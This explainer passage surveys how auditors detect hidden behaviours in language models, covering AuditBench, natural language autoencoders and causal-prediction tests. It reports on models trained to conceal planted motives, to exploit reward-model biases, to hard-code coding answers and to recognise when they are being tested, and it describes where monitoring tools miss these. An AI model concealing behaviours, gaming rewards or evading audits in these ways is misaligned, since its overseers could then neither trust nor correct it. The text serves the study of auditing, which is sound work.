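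The result depends on how researchers measure success. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way to compare methods when the user does not know the cue, and concludes that some methods may be effective. The cues planted in both studies (a tag, stripes and a blur) all have ordinary names. Participants had trouble knowing what to look for, but they could have understood the cue at once if someone had described it.

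### What must an auditor name in advance?

Audits of language models differ in how much someone has to specify before the search begins.

| Method | What someone must specify first | Where human concepts enter |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | A concept, with labelled examples | From the start |
| Feature dictionary | No concept | When someone labels or searches the entries |
| Free-text description of activations | No concept | In the words of the description |
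| Behavioural test | Situations to try, or outputs that count as bad | When someone judges the outputs |

A probe has the same limit as TCAV. A sparse autoencoder needs no list of concepts, but it can miss a concept that was rare in its own training text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe earlier research by Trenton Bricken and others in which auditing agents (language models that carry out an investigation) found a hidden motive when the autoencoder's training text included documents about it, but failed when those documents were left out.

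Free-text descriptions are more open-ended than an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about activations, because an auditor using an oracle has to think of the question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that a question can suggest its own answer. If an auditor asks whether a model represents its user as Russian, the oracle may answer yes because that seems plausible.

Another approach is to compare two versions of a model. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's activations from those of a version trained to conceal a secret word, and turned the difference into text. For most of the test models, the text revealed the word. The auditor doesn't need a list of concepts to look for, but does need an earlier version that lacks the behaviour. The checks that found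 subliminal traits in finished student models also depend on such a comparison.

### Hidden behaviours in 56 language models

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compares auditing tools on 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B trained to have hidden behaviours. There are 14 behaviours, such as inventing citations about AI safety, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. The researchers implanted each behaviour in two ways, with sample conversations or with 40,000 invented documents about the model. They then used either a milder or a stronger method to train each model not to admit to its behaviour, which gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

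The auditor was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which had no list of the behaviours. It chatted with the model under test, sometimes with an extra tool, and then submitted ten guesses. A run succeeded if a classifier judged that any of the guesses matched the real behaviour. Each combination of model and tool had 16 runs.

| Auditor's tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
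| Chat, plus steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat, plus summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus forced opening words, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus having the model write the user's messages, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus having the model continue raw text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |

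The auditor could find behaviours that show up in ordinary answers, such as flattery, through chat alone. This supports the reply that an auditor can catch bad behaviour in outputs without knowing its cause. The three most successful tools each used a helper model to write up to 100 varied prompts at once, and none looked inside the model being audited. When the auditor wrote its own prompts for the same three techniques, it succeeded only about 35% of the time, no better than with chat alone.

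Tools that read or changed activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the milder concealment training. They made almost no difference on the corresponding models that had learned from conversations, and after the stronger concealment training they did more than three percentage points worse than chat alone. In the hardest group, no tool of any kind improved on chat by more than 2.1 points.

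Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without the auditor, by checking whether its outputs contained strong evidence of the real behaviour. Tools that did well on this test did not always help the auditor. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and give several reasons for it.

- The auditor often ignored a useful tool. In two thirds of the runs where it could have the model continue raw text, it never did so.
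- Some tools distracted it. Models steered towards honesty admitted to faults they did not have, and the auditor investigated them.
- The auditor could have relevant evidence and still not work out what it meant. For a model that cheats on coding problems by hard-coding the expected answers, the dictionary pointed to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The auditor went on asking general questions about puzzles and code.

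A readable label was therefore not enough in the last of these cases, but it was enough in others. One model was sceptical of AI regulation only when specific laws came up. The auditor identified this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, and in 8 of 16 with the dictionary, which showed features related to AI governance.

Every behaviour in AuditBench has a short description, because the researchers needed one to generate the training data and grade the auditor's guesses. The benchmark therefore measures how well an auditor finds behaviours that can be described but are not on a list, and it cannot measure how well one would find a behaviour that nobody can describe. Its behaviours may also be easier to find than natural ones, since narrow fine-tuning can leave clear traces in activations.

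### Turning activations into sentences

In May 2026 Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced natural language autoencoders, which describe activations without requiring researchers to choose concepts first. Each autoencoder consists of two modified copies of the model under study.

1. The verbaliser receives an activation h in place of a word and writes a description, usually four or five short passages.
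2. The reconstructor reads only the description and produces its own estimate of the activation, ĥ.
3. Training improves both copies so that ĥ gets closer to h. The verbaliser learns by trial and error, and its reward is higher when the reconstructor's error is smaller.

The researchers measure success as the fraction of variance explained:

1 − E[ ‖h − ĥ‖² ] / E[ ‖h − h̄‖² ]

where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average gives 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. Three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

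This objective doesn't require the description to make sense to people. In early experiments, some runs produced garbled text even as the reconstruction improved. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on another Claude model's summaries of passages, which was enough to reach a reconstruction score of 0.3 to 0.4, and later penalised the verbaliser for drifting too far from that style. To check whether the finished descriptions contained a private code, they reworded them, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. None of these changes reduced the score by much.

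The descriptions have helped explain real problems. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions kept mentioning Russian before the model had written any, which led the researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers. In another case, the descriptions indicated that the model planned to end a rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to refer to a mouse, converted both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The model then changed its rhyme about half the time.

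However, the descriptions also contain invented details. One description for the rhyme about the rabbit quoted a line about wearing a white jacket that was not in the text. Claims about the general theme were true more often than specific ones, and claims that recurred across neighbouring words were more reliable than isolated ones. These comparisons cover only claims about the text, which a reader can check.

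### An audit of a deliberately misaligned model

The researchers also tested the method on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Samuel Marks and others had trained to have a hidden motive. Its training text included documents about an invented Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. Marks and colleagues then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases, for instance by putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide this. To succeed, an auditing agent had to discover that the model's odd habits were attempts to exploit known biases.

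Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that auditing agents without access to the training data succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts when they had a natural language autoencoder, and in less than 3% when they didn't, even with other interpretability tools. A sparse autoencoder showed a feature for chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected the model's habits. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions sometimes named that idea directly.

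The researchers had trained the autoencoder on general text, without the documents about the Oxford study, but its two parts started as copies of the misaligned model and so already contained what that model had learned. The layer also mattered. Descriptions from autoencoders that read a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models. The descriptions did not help agents find more of the odd habits. When agents could search the pretraining text, which contained the invented study, they did well with search alone.

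A success rate of 12% to 15% is useful for finding problems but gives little reassurance when an audit finds nothing. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has such a motive, runs one audit that would detect it 13% of the time, and finds nothing. If the audit never raises false alarms, the chance falls only to about 47% (0.87 / 1.87). Twenty independent audits would all miss the motive about 6% of the time, but repeated audits with the same tool may not be independent, because they may fail for the same reason.

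### Can a description be useful and still be false?

If an activation can be reconstructed well from a description, the description contains enough information to recover it. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the description may still not be a true account of what the activation does. Similarly, "the one next to the bank" can tell a person which building is meant without telling them what it is used for.

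Šekrst and Geld apply this argument to findings that Claude suspected it was in a test. Anthropic reports signs of this suspicion in the descriptions for 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and for less than 1% of real conversations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues showed that the signs became less frequent when they made test prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld accept that something in the activations tracks the difference between tests and real use, but say it could reflect the prompts' artificial style rather than a belief about being tested. They also warn that regulators may treat the absence of a suspicious description as proof of innocence.

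Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested how well descriptions separate true accounts from false ones. For one published autoencoder, the test used the reconstructor to determine which account better matched the real activation. The reconstructor picked the right account over accounts of activations from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. When the false account differed from the right one in a single claim, it chose correctly only 60.2% of the time. With 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 points, that is not clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

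Denamganaï expects a human reader to do worse, since the judge could see the real activation. But the experiment treated the autoencoder's original descriptions as true and made false ones by inserting content that was not in the conversation. The originals probably contained invented content too, so some "true" descriptions may have been partly false, which would make the task harder.

Further training can reduce the errors. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, rewarded verifiably true claims and penalized false ones during a short final stage of training, which made the descriptions substantially more accurate. Doing this throughout training made the descriptions vague. The reward covers only claims that a judge can check, so it doesn't directly correct false claims about what the model is thinking.

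### What might the missing variance hold?

If an autoencoder recovers 60% to 80% of the variance in a model's activations, 20% to 40% is missing. The missing share doesn't measure how much of the model's behaviour is unexplained, because variance measures how much an activation changes, not how much the change affects behaviour. Suppose an activation varies equally in 1,000 independent directions and the model's decision depends on one of them. A description that captured only the other 999 would recover 99.9% of the variance and omit the direction that determines the decision.

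Much of what the descriptions leave out may be ordinary detail. The summaries used at the start of training already scored 0.3 to 0.4, so much of the variance must reflect the text's topic and style. A description is under 500 tokens, which may not leave room for exact wording or for facts from many pages earlier.

Bazzani and Mossing give three reasons why information useful to an auditor might not appear in the descriptions, based on experiments with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B.

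- It may not be in the activation. One of their tests asked whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Scores stopped improving early in training, and changes to the method did not help.
- It may be in the activation but add little to the training score. The descriptions became worse at revealing how the model solved mathematics problems and when a book was written, even as the reconstruction continued to improve.
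- The verbaliser may not yet have learned to report it. Descriptions kept getting better at revealing a secret word for most of training.

The decline on mathematics and book dates is good evidence that autoencoders can lose useful information even as their scores rise. An auditor therefore cannot assume that an autoencoder explaining 0.8 of the variance will be more informative than one explaining 0.6.

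An audit can also miss information that is in a different layer from the one it reads. Bazzani and Mossing's standard autoencoder read activations from layer 24. When they inserted a concept at layer 12, the same autoencoder detected it more reliably from an activation taken at layer 12 or 18 than at layer 24. An autoencoder that read 28 layers at once was better at detecting such concepts.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility that some information is "unverbalizable". For example, a model with a hidden trigger phrase might be unable to say what the phrase is, though other methods could find it in the model's activations. The researchers don't know how common this is, and they still found problems in their own audits.

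The missing variance could also include features that no human concept captures, but the figure isn't evidence that it does. The reconstructor can also recover a feature from a description that doesn't fit it. If an unfamiliar feature accounts for a lot of variance, training rewards the verbaliser for using whichever existing words best help the reconstructor recover it. The reconstructor started as a copy of the same model, so it may respond to an odd word choice that would mislead a person, as Gemma did when "lack" made its answers short. The rewording tests make a widespread private code unlikely, but they would not rule out a few words used in this way.

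Descriptions of a model's activations can reveal things about its input that the model does not report. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to infer an essay writer's native language, a blogger's age group and the period of a book. It was usually more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the original text. The researchers chose these familiar categories in advance, so the result does not show that the model uses concepts people lack.

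### Does an explanation predict what changes the answer?

An auditor can test an explanation without determining what the activations mean. If the explanation names the real cause of a behaviour, it should help someone predict what happens when that cause is removed. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, used this idea to evaluate interpretability tools on behaviours that nobody had planted.

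For example, the function call randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Google's Gemma 3 described the range as 2 to 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers replaced the misleading parameter names "max" and "min" with "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only 1 of 30.

An automated system produced thousands of such cases.

1. It collected 30 answers to each of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots.
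2. Claude Opus 4.6 read the answers and picked out unexpected behaviours.
3. The same model proposed causes and tested 5 to 15 edits to each prompt, with fresh answers after every edit.
4. A judge checked whether the experiments supported the explanation.

The researchers then gave Claude Opus 4.8 the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked it to estimate the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. The right answer was "yes" if the edit had changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and "no" if the change was at most 15. In some runs, the predictor could also use an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. The table gives the AUC on 1,294 claims about Gemma 3 for predictors from three companies.

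| Information available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Plus activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Plus natural language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Plus sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any predictor, and two of them made Gemini considerably worse. Changing the number of tool calls and the number of words examined made no difference.

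The outputs usually mentioned both what the edit changed and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. The natural language autoencoder explicitly stated the cause for only three of the 479 edits that changed the behaviour. In one case, a request named no one, and Gemma chose the streamer "xqc", which it had copied from the default settings of an unrelated tool in the prompt. The descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and the predictor wrongly concluded that Gemma had picked a famous example.

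This need not conflict with the successful audits of planted behaviours, because the tasks differ. Fine-tuning a model to keep a secret can make the secret appear in its activations even when nothing in the prompt mentions it, so an auditor can look for whatever seems out of place. When a behaviour was not planted, its cause is often an ordinary part of the prompt, and the auditor has to work out which part mattered.

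Karvonen and colleagues also question how much the published descriptions added. They summarised four behaviours that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had explained, leaving out the causes, and asked two older Claude models to guess what the causes were. Each model had the right cause among its first three guesses in at least six of ten attempts. People who already knew the answers wrote the summaries, which may have made the guessing easier. Still, the results suggest that an auditor could have thought of most of the causes found so far.

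Training a model to predict its own behaviour improved its predictions, including on kinds of prompt it had not seen in training. But a different model trained on the same data predicted the first model's behaviour equally well, so there was no sign that the first model was using knowledge of its own workings that an outsider would lack.

These tests also favour causes that people can state. The researchers dropped explanations that a judge found too vague, such as that a model tends to pick a certain name for a character when several elements appear together in a story. Small changes in phrasing can change a character's name from Sarah to Anna, and the researchers did not expect anyone to be able to predict this from a property they could currently put into words. This filter, together with a step that balanced true and false claims, reduced the claims about Gemma from 4,433 to 1,637. The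 tools did not help on the unfiltered claims either, so the filter does not explain their failure. But if the model relies on features without names, their effects are more likely to be among the removed cases.
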